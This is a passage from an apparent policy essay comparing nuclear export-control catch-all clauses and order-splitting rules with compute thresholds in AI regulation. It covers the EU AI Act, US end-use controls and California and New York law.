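The fines on PPG's companies came to more than a hundred times the proceeds from the paint. Spanish law, by contrast, sets sentences for smuggling by the value of the goods. Bauer and Bromley consider value a poor measure of how serious an export offence is, and the PPG case supports them, since cheap goods may be what a nuclear programme lacks. They also argue that a heavy fine, or the publicity of a judgment, can deter as effectively as prison. That is more plausible for a company with a reputation to protect than for a dealer who can close one firm and open another.

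### What few convictions show

It is impossible to tell from published figures how many convictions rest on a catch-all. Bauer and Bromley give no number, and their closest figure is that Germany, the EU's largest exporter, generally handles between 10 and 99 criminal proceedings a year for export control violations of all kinds. Catch-all cases are no easier to count in American case digests. BIS (2024) places 25 entries under headings for controls on weapons of mass destruction, which cover chemical, biological and missile cases as well as nuclear ones. The mid-2010s edition puts the PPG case in its chapter on the control list, although the paint was not on the list.

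Critics can reasonably see the small number of cases as a sign of weak enforcement. Customs officers who rarely meet an export offence get little practice in recognising one, and managers who see few cases have little reason to pay for more training. Officers then detect fewer offences, which seems to justify giving enforcement a low priority. The SIPRI study describes this cycle and says that most EU states had not given enforcement more staff as the rules grew more complicated.

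Defenders of the system reply that export controls work by stopping goods before they leave. When British officials refuse a licence under the WMD catch-all, as they did 34 times in 2025, the sale stops and there is nothing to prosecute. Most British enforcement actions end in a warning letter, and the most common fault is missing or incomplete documents. In the years before 2014, only about 3 per cent of the violations that American companies reported themselves led to a civil penalty, according to BIS. Intelligence services may also prefer to disrupt a purchase quietly to protect a source. Convictions are therefore a small and unusual part of what officials do.

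The court cases show a weakness in this reply, because stopping one shipment does not always stop the purchase. In each of the following three cases, a government would have recorded a successful refusal. PPG's subsidiary agreed on its detour a week after hearing that the licence had been refused, and Euroturbine kept selling after its licence refusals and its notice. In 2010 British officials blocked exports by Pairs Aviation, an aircraft parts trader. Its owners and their partner then began sending parts for fighter jets to Iran through the Netherlands and Malaysia, and the illegal trade continued until 2016.

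These examples cannot show how often refusals fail, because court records omit firms that accepted a refusal and, more worryingly, firms that disobeyed without being caught.

Recent penalty totals do not settle the question either. BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with about $16 million in 2024. One company, Cadence Design Systems, paid $95 million for selling chip-design products to organisations on the Entity List. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials for illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to China. A single settlement can make up a large part of a year's total, so the roughly twentyfold rise from 2024 to 2025 may reflect which cases officials closed that year as much as how many firms broke the law.

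The two sides are mostly talking about different exporters. Refusals, warnings and advice work on firms that are willing to ask, and for those firms a low number of convictions is not a concern. They have little effect on a seller who intends to evade the rules, as Bauer and Bromley say of efforts to encourage compliance in general. Such a seller weighs the chance of being caught and the likely sentence. Eight years between arrest and trial, followed by a month in prison, is a weak deterrent, so for this group the shortage of convictions does point to weak control.

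It would be better to test the controls by following refused buyers and counting how many gave up and how many found another seller than by counting convictions or refusals. In 2019 EU governments shared their refusals with one another, but mainly to identify "essentially identical" transactions, and the system did not flag exporters who had caused concern elsewhere.

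## Whether the controls work when an order is split

A buyer that one seller turns away can try another, and a careful buyer may divide the purchase before anyone has had a reason to refuse it. Order-splitting means dividing a purchase by amount, seller or component so that no single transaction meets a limit or looks suspicious. Each way of doing it undermines a different kind of rule:

- dividing the amount keeps each order under a limit on quantity or value;
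- spreading the order over several sellers leaves each of them with a small part of the picture;
- buying components avoids an entry that names only the finished machine.

Choosing an item just below a control parameter, such as the 379 mm pump, has the same aim as splitting an order. A counting rule can't cover such items because they are unlisted in any quantity, so only a catch-all can control them.

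### Limits on quantity

Some Trigger List entries apply only above a certain quantity, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group usually counts per recipient country over a calendar year. Deuterium is the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water, which some reactors need. Its entry applies once exports to one country for use in reactors exceed 200 kg of deuterium atoms in a calendar year, the amount in about a tonne of heavy water. The yearly limit is 500 kg for natural uranium and 1,000 kg each for depleted uranium and thorium. For plutonium and enriched uranium, the limit is 50 "effective grams", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium.

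Applying the controls to a country's yearly total prevents most evasion by splitting an order into smaller amounts. Suppose buyers in one country order deuterium for reactors in batches of 25 kg. The ninth batch of the year takes the total to 225 kg and brings the trade under the guidelines, even if nine different companies placed the orders.

The total restarts each January, so it is looser than a total over any twelve months, and the guidelines contain no procedure for adding up exports from different supplier states. These gaps matter little for heavy water, because few countries sell it and a reactor typically needs many tonnes. But any limit on a cumulative quantity, including a compute threshold for AI training, needs a counting period and a rule about whose totals to combine.

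The graphite entry has neither. It applies to very pure, dense graphite for reactors in quantities above 1 kg, and it doesn't specify whether that limit is per shipment, contract or customer. The low limit largely makes up for this, because a buyer who needed 100 tonnes would have to arrange 100,000 purchases of a kilogram each. Zirconium tubes for cladding reactor fuel have a similar limit of 10 kg, also with no time period.

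For deuterium and graphite, the intended use matters at least as much as the quantity, because the supplier's government decides whether an export is for a reactor. A buyer who convinces officials that the graphite is for a steelworks has no reason to split the order.

### The American ban on splitting

The LVS exception lets American exporters send certain listed goods to a designated group of countries without a licence if the order is within a dollar limit. Each eligible entry on the control list has its own limit. BIS forbids exporters to present an order above the limit as two or more orders, or to divide it among shipments to make it look small. Exporters and their customers also may not "structure or adjust orders" to meet the limit. An order that really is below the limit can still be shipped in several consignments.

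These bans depend on why the orders are small, which may be hard to prove. The rule therefore adds a yearly cap that applies regardless of intent. In a calendar year, one recipient may receive goods under a single list entry worth no more than twelve times the order limit without a licence. If the limit were $5,000, the cap would be $60,000, and further orders would need a licence. The cap applies to the final recipient, so sending the goods through several intermediaries doesn't raise it.

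The rule also prevents some ways of understating an order's value. The exporter must value the goods at the selling price or the American market price, whichever is higher, and cannot deduct the value of any parts that would need no licence on their own. The rule doesn't specify whether the cap counts sales by other exporters to the same recipient, but in practice an exporter can add up only its own invoices.

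The license exception for shipments of limited value (LVS) covers listed goods, and a seller that knows of a forbidden nuclear use cannot rely on it. According to the eCFR, the American nuclear catch-all has no minimum value. Its one exception lets exporters send certain technology and software to the 22 countries that are already exempt from the knowledge rule.

### The German exemption for small contracts

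Germany has a national nuclear catch-all that does have a minimum value. It supplements Article 4 of the EU regulation, and German customs (Zoll) describes it as an additional restriction in *Dual-use items*. Section 9 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, in the English text of RespectUs' *Aussenwirtschaftsverordnung (AWV)* (2024), covers unlisted goods for building or running a nuclear facility in Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan or Syria. An exporter needs a licence if BAFA, the licensing office, has informed it of such a use. If the exporter itself knows of such a use, it must notify BAFA and wait for a decision.

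Article 4 alone places no duty on a German manufacturer that learns its pumps are for a declared enrichment plant, because the stated use is civil. But if the plant is in Iran or Pakistan, section 9 requires the manufacturer to notify BAFA. A parallel provision covers goods that go first to a dealer elsewhere in the EU and then on to one of the nine countries.

But none of this applies if the contract is for goods worth €5,000 or less. Software and technology never qualify for the exemption. In 2010, the ordinance that section 9 replaced, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Durchführung des Außenwirtschaftsgesetzes* (1986), set the limit at €2,500, and its list of countries also included India.

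German law has a rule against splitting. The *Außenwirtschaftsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013, in its 2017 text) provides that when a transaction is part of a single economic operation, the value of the whole operation counts towards any limit. Ten contracts of €4,500 for the same plant would therefore count as €45,000. The act also treats several German branches of one foreign company as a single branch, so dividing a sale between them should not create separate exporters.

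The German test is more flexible than the American cap and harder to apply. It has no yearly allowance for a buyer to use up, but it has no fixed period either, so it is open to argument whether two orders placed eight months apart belong to one operation. Under the American rule, a clerk can add up the year's invoices. If ten German firms each sell €4,500 of goods to the same plant, a court might treat the sales as one operation, but none of the firms would know about the other nine.

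The exemption is limited because section 9 doesn't apply to deals covered by Article 4, which has no minimum value. A firm that knows its valves are for a bomb must therefore notify BAFA even if they cost €50. The exemption leaves a gap for cheap goods going to a nuclear facility whose link to weapons is unproven. In that case even an official notice under section 9 creates no licence requirement. Officials could still act under Article 4 if they thought the goods might be for a weapon. They could also issue an individual order under the act to avert a danger, but it would lapse after six months unless an ordinance replaced it.

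Both remedies require officials to know about the sale, and the exemption removes the duty to notify them. The exemption is probably meant to spare firms and officials the paperwork on minor spare parts. That aim is reasonable if cheap goods matter little, but the court cases cast doubt on that assumption. PPG's subsidiary earned only $32,319 from three shipments of reactor paint, and the five sales of drone wire in the TE Connectivity case averaged about $6,900. A better exemption would drop the licence but keep the notification, perhaps as a short online form, so that BAFA could at least see several small contracts for the same plant.

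### Buying the parts

The general notes to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list cover both listed items shipped as parts and listed parts built into unlisted machines. Under Note 3, listed parts inside an unlisted machine are controlled only if they are its principal element. Governments are to judge this by the quantity and value of the parts and the know-how in them. One listed pump in a large packaging line is a minor part of the purchase, while ten of them mounted on a cheap frame are obviously the main reason for it.

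Under Note 4, each government is to take "such action as it can" against the supply of a listed machine in pieces, but the 2023 list still does not define component parts. The Trigger List has the same note. A definition is hard to write because almost every machine contains bolts, seals and bearings that thousands of firms sell. Including them would bring ordinary trade under licence, but leaving them out would let a patient buyer go on ordering most of the machine.

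The lists deal with split orders by naming the most important parts. The entry for reactor vessels also covers major factory-made parts of a vessel, including its head. The entry for complete reactors covers the whole set of major items, and governments keep the right to extend the procedures to other items within the reactor's boundary. The dual-use list covers software that lets any combination of electronic devices work as a machine tool's control unit. A buyer who assembles a controller from ordinary electronics still needs that software.

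The catch-all is the only control on parts that are not listed in any entry. Its words "in their entirety or in part" also cover the reverse of splitting, where a small weapons purchase is hidden inside a large legitimate order. Its weak point is that it depends on what the seller can infer, and a firm that sells bearings is far less likely to guess that they are for a bomb programme than a firm that sells large vacuum pumps.

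### One seller and many small orders

A customer who buys from one seller gains nothing by splitting an order if the catch-all has no minimum value. Suppose a manufacturer knows or suspects that the 100 pumps a trading company wants are for a bomb programme. Any duty that national law attaches to that knowledge or suspicion applies equally to one order for 100 pumps and to each of ten orders for ten.

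Splitting an order may even help the manufacturer notice something suspicious. If a customer places ten orders in a year, the manufacturer has ten chances to ask about the plant and can compare the running total with the customer's stated business. If the customer never asks for spare parts, that also becomes more obvious with each order.

The argument assumes that the seller recognises its customer each time. A company may not add up orders placed with different sales offices, and a buyer can use several company names. TE Connectivity's staff used numbers in place of customers' names, which would also have hidden any pattern of small orders from its compliance officers. Rules that count one employee's knowledge as the company's give firms a reason to keep central records, but the rules work only if someone reads those records.

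### Many sellers

Under a catch-all, a seller's duty depends on what that seller knows or suspects, so splitting an order among many sellers leaves each with less evidence. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and use the order for 100 pumps.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a manufacturer asked for all 100 pumps would report the order to its government, because the quantity is unusual for a customer that won't name its plant. An order for ten pumps looks ordinary, so suppose the chance that its seller would report it is only 5 per cent. If the buyer goes to ten such sellers, the chance that none of them reports the order is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 40 per cent.

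Splitting the order cuts the chance of any report from 60 to 40 per cent. The larger loss is that a report may stop far fewer pumps. If the single manufacturer reports, officials can stop all 100 pumps, but if one of the ten sellers reports, they can stop only ten unless they also find the other orders.

| | One seller of 100 pumps | Ten sellers of 10 pumps each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one report | 60% | 40% |
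| Pumps stopped on average, if a report stops only that seller's order | 60 | 5 |
| Pumps stopped on average, if the first report also stops all later orders | 60 | 24 |
| Pumps stopped on average, if the first report stops all ten orders | 60 | 40 |

The third row shows what happens if the orders go out one after another and the earlier pumps have already left when the first report arrives. The last row shows what happens if officials identify every seller before any pumps ship, which is the best that sharing information could achieve.

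Ten small sellers are as likely as the single seller to produce at least one report if each reports with a probability q of about 8.8 per cent, the solution to 1 − (1 − q)^10 = 0.60. Raising q from 5 to 8.8 per cent seems a modest goal, and a government might achieve it by warning all the makers of a certain kind of pump. But if officials can't connect the orders, each of the ten sellers would have to report with a probability of 60 per cent to stop as many pumps on average as the single seller would.

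The calculation assumes that the ten sellers are alike and judge independently. Neither assumption is quite right, and the two errors bias the result in opposite directions. If one seller is a specialist who reports such orders half the time and the other nine never report, the average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report rises to 50 per cent. However, all ten sellers probably hear the same cover story. If the story is weak half the time, so that each seller reports with a probability of 10 per cent, and perfect the other half, so that nobody reports, the average is again 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 33 per cent.

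Splitting the order also makes more work for the buyer. It has to negotiate ten contracts, answer ten sets of questions about the end use, and keep the answers consistent in case anyone compares them. It may end up with pumps of several makes that need different spare parts. These burdens are not in the table, but they may be why a buyer confident of its cover story would place one large order.

### Why pooling matters more than reporting

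A single report about ten pumps is weak evidence, and officials who receive it have to decide how much effort it deserves. Suppose again that one buyer in 10,000 is buying for a weapons programme, and that a seller reports 5 per cent of orders from such buyers and 0.1 per cent of orders from honest ones. An order from a weapons buyer is then 50 times as likely to be reported as an order from an honest one. But the chance that a reported buyer is buying for a weapons programme is still only about 1 in 200, because honest buyers are so much more numerous.

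If two sellers independently report the same buyer, the factor of 50 applies twice and becomes 2,500. The chance that the buyer is a real one rises to about 1 in 5, which would justify a serious investigation. But in the example of ten sellers, the chance that two or more report is only about 9 per cent. The reports also help only if they reach the same office and name the same buyer.

Pooling therefore needs a system that brings together reports about the same buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has one for listed goods, its system of denial notifications. Under NSG rules, governments should be especially restrained in sending sensitive equipment, such as enrichment technology, to a state where organisations are the subject of active denials from more than one member. Spreading purchases over several supplier states can therefore count against the buyer's country. However, the rule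 refers to denial notifications under Part 2 of the NSG guidelines, and members have no duty to notify a refusal based on a catch-all control, so refusals of unlisted pumps may never be counted.

Officials also consider a buyer's record when they decide on a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the eCFR both include among the factors whether the end-user has engaged in clandestine procurement and whether a government has refused it goods before. But this check happens only after a seller applies for a licence, and nine of the ten sellers in the example probably never will.

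A government that has identified the buyer can do better by informing every seller at once, as the American bureau can by amending its regulations. Splitting an order among American sellers then doesn't help the buyer, at least while it keeps using the same name. But the notice is public, so the buyer learns that officials are watching it.

The British advisory service comes close to pooling for firms that have doubts, because their enquiries all go to one office, which is well placed to notice when several firms ask about the same trading company. The published figures don't include how often it does. Noticing also depends on the buyer using one name, and a buyer who has found ten sellers can probably set up more than one company.

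### Split purchases in the court records

Among the cases Bauer and Bromley describe, the purchase of valves for Iran's Arak reactor is the clearest example of an order split among suppliers in different countries. A German firm and an Indian firm supplied the same buyer with the same kind of goods, yet a German court convicted four men while the Indian authorities found no breach. The outcomes differed because of what each firm knew and the law of its country.

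BAFA's warnings did not stop the German firm's owner from selling, but they helped convict him. A similar warning would have made it much harder for the Indian firm to claim ignorance. This suggests that warning a whole industry is worthwhile even if some firms ignore it, because it makes honest firms more alert and takes away an excuse from the others.

Euroturbine was one seller with many apparent customers, so an official looking at exports to any one of its shell companies would have seen only part of the trade. But the Dutch authorities had all of the licence refusals, the notice and the intelligence, which probably made it easier to connect the shipments.

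Connecting the parts of a split order is harder across borders. After British officials blocked their exports, Pairs Aviation's owners kept up the trade through two other countries for years. Spanish officers, with British help, did better with the two metal-forming machines, but they already had a particular shipment to follow. When a purchase is spread over ten honest sellers, investigators have no such starting point.

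None of these accounts describes a shared refusal or a seller's report exposing a split order, but court records would not include a refusal or report that stopped a sale early.

The way EU members compared refusals in 2019 is a more definite weakness. A search for "essentially identical" transactions catches a buyer who takes a refused order unchanged to a second country, but it would miss one who orders valves in one state, gauges in another and pumps in a third. Linking those orders would require searching by buyer, address and end use, and including the doubts of sellers who never applied for a licence. The resulting register would also name many honest companies, which would have a fair claim to know they were on it and to challenge the entry.

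## AI work that a compute threshold misses, and the laws that reach it

A yearly limit on deuterium works because a heavy-water reactor needs about as much heavy water today as it did decades ago. But the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed compute threshold covers less each year. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a California law sets one at 10^26. Developers can train a capable model with less computation than either threshold by using better methods, starting from someone else's model, or training on a stronger model's outputs. They can also train a modest model and use more computation each time they run it, and several firms can share the training of one model.

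### How fast the requirement falls

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of a little under three each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

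A newer estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI with two researchers at Google DeepMind, is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Developers sometimes train a family of models of different sizes with the same recipe, and comparing the members of three such families gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. When b rises by that much, log F can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, without any loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the same capability needs about a sixth of the compute a year later.

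The weak point is k. All three model families come from Meta's Llama series, yet they give different results. Llama 2 implies a gain of about fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold. The full range is from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, obtained higher figures still in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pre-training. For each level of ability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median gain in compute efficiency was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60 times. The author expected a gain of 20 times in the following year, with an 80 per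 cent interval from 2 to 200.

The table applies these rates to a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed in two years | Same figure across the stated range | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 to 10^26 | 15 months |
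| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 10 months |

A threefold gain each year divides the compute requirement by 9 after two years, a sixfold gain by 36, and a sixteenfold gain by 256. The MIRI range comes from the author's forecast for a single year, so applying it to two years extends it beyond the period it was meant to cover. At the two higher central rates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set to catch a certain ability would start to miss it within about fifteen months.

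MIRI's figures have drawn the most criticism. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the sixfold estimate, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. His objection to the spread of results is harder to answer. The gains for single levels of ability ran from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which suggests the method is fragile. He also thought the newest models were more likely to be tuned to the tests.

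Even so, Shah agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. He predicted that within a year, matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would take only around 3 × 10^23, about 13 times less. So the two sides disagreed much less than their argument suggests.

A deeper doubt is what the rates measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that better training data may explain most of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also finds much smaller gains at small scales. If progress comes in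 rare jumps, a steady yearly rate is a poor guide to any particular two years, and a threshold that seemed safe for a long time could quickly become obsolete.

These rates apply most directly to repeating a result that someone has already achieved. MIRI calls this catch-up and treats it separately from progress at the frontier, the level of the most capable models. The first developer to reach a new level will probably still need a very large training run, so a threshold will still cover the newest and strongest models but miss those that match them a year or two later. That is acceptable if the aim is to watch the leading developers, but if the concern is a fixed danger, such as useful help with a weapon, the later models matter just as much, and more people can afford to make them.

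Cheaper hardware widens the group further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with a threefold annual gain from better methods, this divides the cost of a given result by 3.9 each year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $6.6 million after two years. The paper concludes that monitoring must either cover more compute over time or cover a great deal from the start.

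### Building on an existing model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually for a particular purpose. It normally takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the original, and the resulting model keeps most of the original's abilities. If a law counts only the compute the fine-tuning firm used, a highly capable model can appear to have taken almost no compute to train.

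Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. MIRI gives it as a reason why catch-up may outpace progress at the frontier, since a model that reaches a new level can produce high-quality training data for smaller ones. Regulators still have a point of control, because a developer must first train the stronger model, probably with enough compute to meet the threshold, and can limit who uses it and for what. That control ends if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

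Computation at the time of use does not count towards a training threshold. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and in Epoch AI's analysis every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A user can often get a better answer by paying for more steps, so two models with the same training total may perform very differently. The cost recurs with every question, which limits mass use but would hardly matter for a single dangerous task. Shah accepted that the tasks models can do today are too cheap for cost to be a safeguard.

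Splitting a training run raises the same questions as splitting an order. A rule that counts computation by data centre will miss a run spread across several, while a rule that counts by model will include the whole run if the developer reports it honestly. When firms share the work, one of them has to know what the others contributed. A law can require them to exchange totals, but each firm still depends on its partners to give accurate ones.

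### Designation in the European Union

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026), a model has this status if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, whatever its training compute.

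The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Training compute is only one of the criteria. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, this power complements the threshold, and the Commission bases its decision on an overall assessment.

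Designation resembles the official notice in export control, but it covers a whole model rather than particular shipments and appears on a public list. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The act also puts a duty on the provider that is not strictly limited to models above the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model has high impact capabilities or it becomes known that it will. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. On a literal reading, a provider would also have to report a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP if tests showed that it matched the strongest available. In practice, providers have a clear measure of compute but no equally clear measure of ability, so few are likely to report on ability alone.

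As of early October 2026, the Commission appears not to have designated any model below the threshold. Its enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

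Officials now have several ways to learn of a model they have overlooked. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting. The Commission has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider. All of these are voluntary, like the British advisory service for exporters.

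Political attention in the EU has focused on where to set the compute threshold. France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By the following spring, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. The Commission gave priority to reviewing the threshold and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

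Those priorities are hard to reconcile. Raising the threshold would relieve providers of obligations for models that are no longer remarkable, but it would leave a larger number of capable models to individual designation, where the criteria matter most. The compute needed for a given ability is falling, which makes 10^25 FLOP both too low to single out the leading models and too high to catch models with that ability.

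### What the EU counts together

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but use it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base enforcement on them.

The guidelines set a lower indicative threshold for the basic category of general-purpose models. A model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is outside the category because it does one narrow task. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is included because it can competently do a wide range of tasks. This exception works much like a catch-all, since the model's abilities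 override the compute figure.

The Commission also requires providers to add up the compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces) and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For distilled models, the compute of the original model counts too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The same applies to quantised models, which store their parameters with less precision so that they need fewer computing resources to run. A small model made from a large one can therefore count as general-purpose even if making it took little additional compute.

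The rules are more lenient for firms that modify another company's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a firm becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^25 FLOP, so a firm that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it would have no duties as a provider, even though that is close to the systemic-risk threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives one-third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the lowest threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model.

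The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary uses. It is much less suitable for finding dangerous modifications, because what a firm teaches a model can matter more than how much training it does. A little training on specialised data could be more worrying than a lot of training to improve the model's French.

### The American end-use statement

The United States has applied its existing catch-all controls to AI training without any figure for FLOP. On 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) stated that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in certain countries, including China. A licence may therefore be needed when a party has "knowledge" that a model will serve such an end use or user. The statement covers three kinds of activity linked to training for organisations headquartered in those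 countries:

- exporting advanced chips, or equipment containing them, to anyone who will use them for that training, such as a foreign cloud provider;
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud provider or similar company already has;
- supporting the training, or working on it, as a US person.

The duty applies to sellers, cloud providers and individuals, and it begins with the same knowledge standard as the nuclear catch-all. It can cover a lawful training run of any size. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* adds that an activity may require a licence even when it involves nothing on the American control list.

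How much a cloud provider must know is less clear. The general condition is knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, but the descriptions of the three activities mention only knowledge that the training is for an organisation in one of the countries. On a natural reading, both are required. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warns that the statement puts cloud providers on notice about such customers, which may let BIS attribute knowledge to them in some cases. The statement's effect is similar to that of the "red flag" letters BIS sends to individual firms about risky buyers, but it applies to the whole industry.

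Companion guidance for sellers says that data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of equipment containing advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny", according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department announces new export compliance expectations related to artificial intelligence*. If each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a 10-megawatt centre holds about 7,100 chips and completes 10^25 FLOP in roughly six weeks. At MIRI's median rate of improvement in methods, the same work would take 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP two years from now, which the centre could complete in a day and a half. As methods improve, sites well below 10 megawatts will also be able to do worrying work, so sellers will learn less from a site's size.

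BIS can also act directly against a foreign organisation by putting it on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence in the countries concerned, even if the organisation has broken no American rule. Listing is a form of designation, based on what officials conclude about the organisation.

No published penalty or Entity List decision appears to rest on the statement so far. That is weak evidence either way, since the statement is recent and export investigations often take years.

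### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model, so releasing a new version does not reset the count. But the act defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a firm that makes small changes to somebody else's model probably has no duties under it. The definition does not mention distillation.

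The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The threshold for an original model was $100 million. Lawmakers later reworked the act to follow California's law more closely, so the 2025 wording shows how a legislature can draft such a rule but is a weaker guide to what developers will have to do when the act takes effect in January 2027.

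California and New York both put the duty on the developer, who knows how much compute it used. Neither state's counting rules depend on suspicion about a model's purpose or let an official cover a single model below the threshold. The New York act cannot have been enforced yet, and there seems to be no California case on record about the counting rule.

### A capable model below every threshold

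Suppose MIRI's median rate holds, and in two years a company uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that can do whatever a 10^26 FLOP model can do today. If the company trained the model from scratch, it has no duties under California's threshold. In the EU, it is an ordinary provider of a general-purpose model, so it must document the model and respect copyright but need not assess systemic risks.

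The Commission could designate the model, but the grounds for doing so are unclear. The guidelines describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and a model that would be at the frontier today might look unremarkable in two years, though it could still do the same harm. The act's flexible route is therefore better at catching an unexpectedly strong new model than one whose dangerous capabilities are no longer new and now cost little to develop. If the company never puts the model on the EU market, the act probably doesn't reach it at all, since the definition leaves out models used for research or development before release.

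The American statement applies to models of any size if the customer is headquartered in one of the listed countries and somebody in the supply chain knows of the weapons use. A cloud provider can check where a customer is based and how many chips it rents. A general-purpose model's use is harder to determine than that of a set of vacuum pumps, because the same model can answer questions about medicine and about explosives. Unless the customer reveals its purpose, the provider may not know of any weapons use.

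Officials cannot designate a model they never hear of, and a duty based on the provider's knowledge does not apply if the provider never learns the model's purpose. An engineer hired to prepare the training data may be the person most likely to notice something wrong. In the EU that engineer can use the whistleblower tool, but neither the AI Act's compute threshold nor the Commission's power to designate models obliges the engineer to report the problem.

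## Whether an AI treaty needs a catch-all clause

The argument for putting a catch-all clause into an AI treaty rests on five claims:

1. A compute threshold will miss some of the AI development that the treaty sets out to control.
2. Somebody other than the developer can notice that development.
3. Governments can put that person or company under a duty to report it.
4. A treaty can define covered AI activity about as clearly as the NSG defines a nuclear explosive activity.
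5. The member states will apply the duty in much the same way.

Governments that adopted nuclear catch-alls relied on counterparts of all five, and their experience bears out some of them much better than others.

### What the drafts leave below the line

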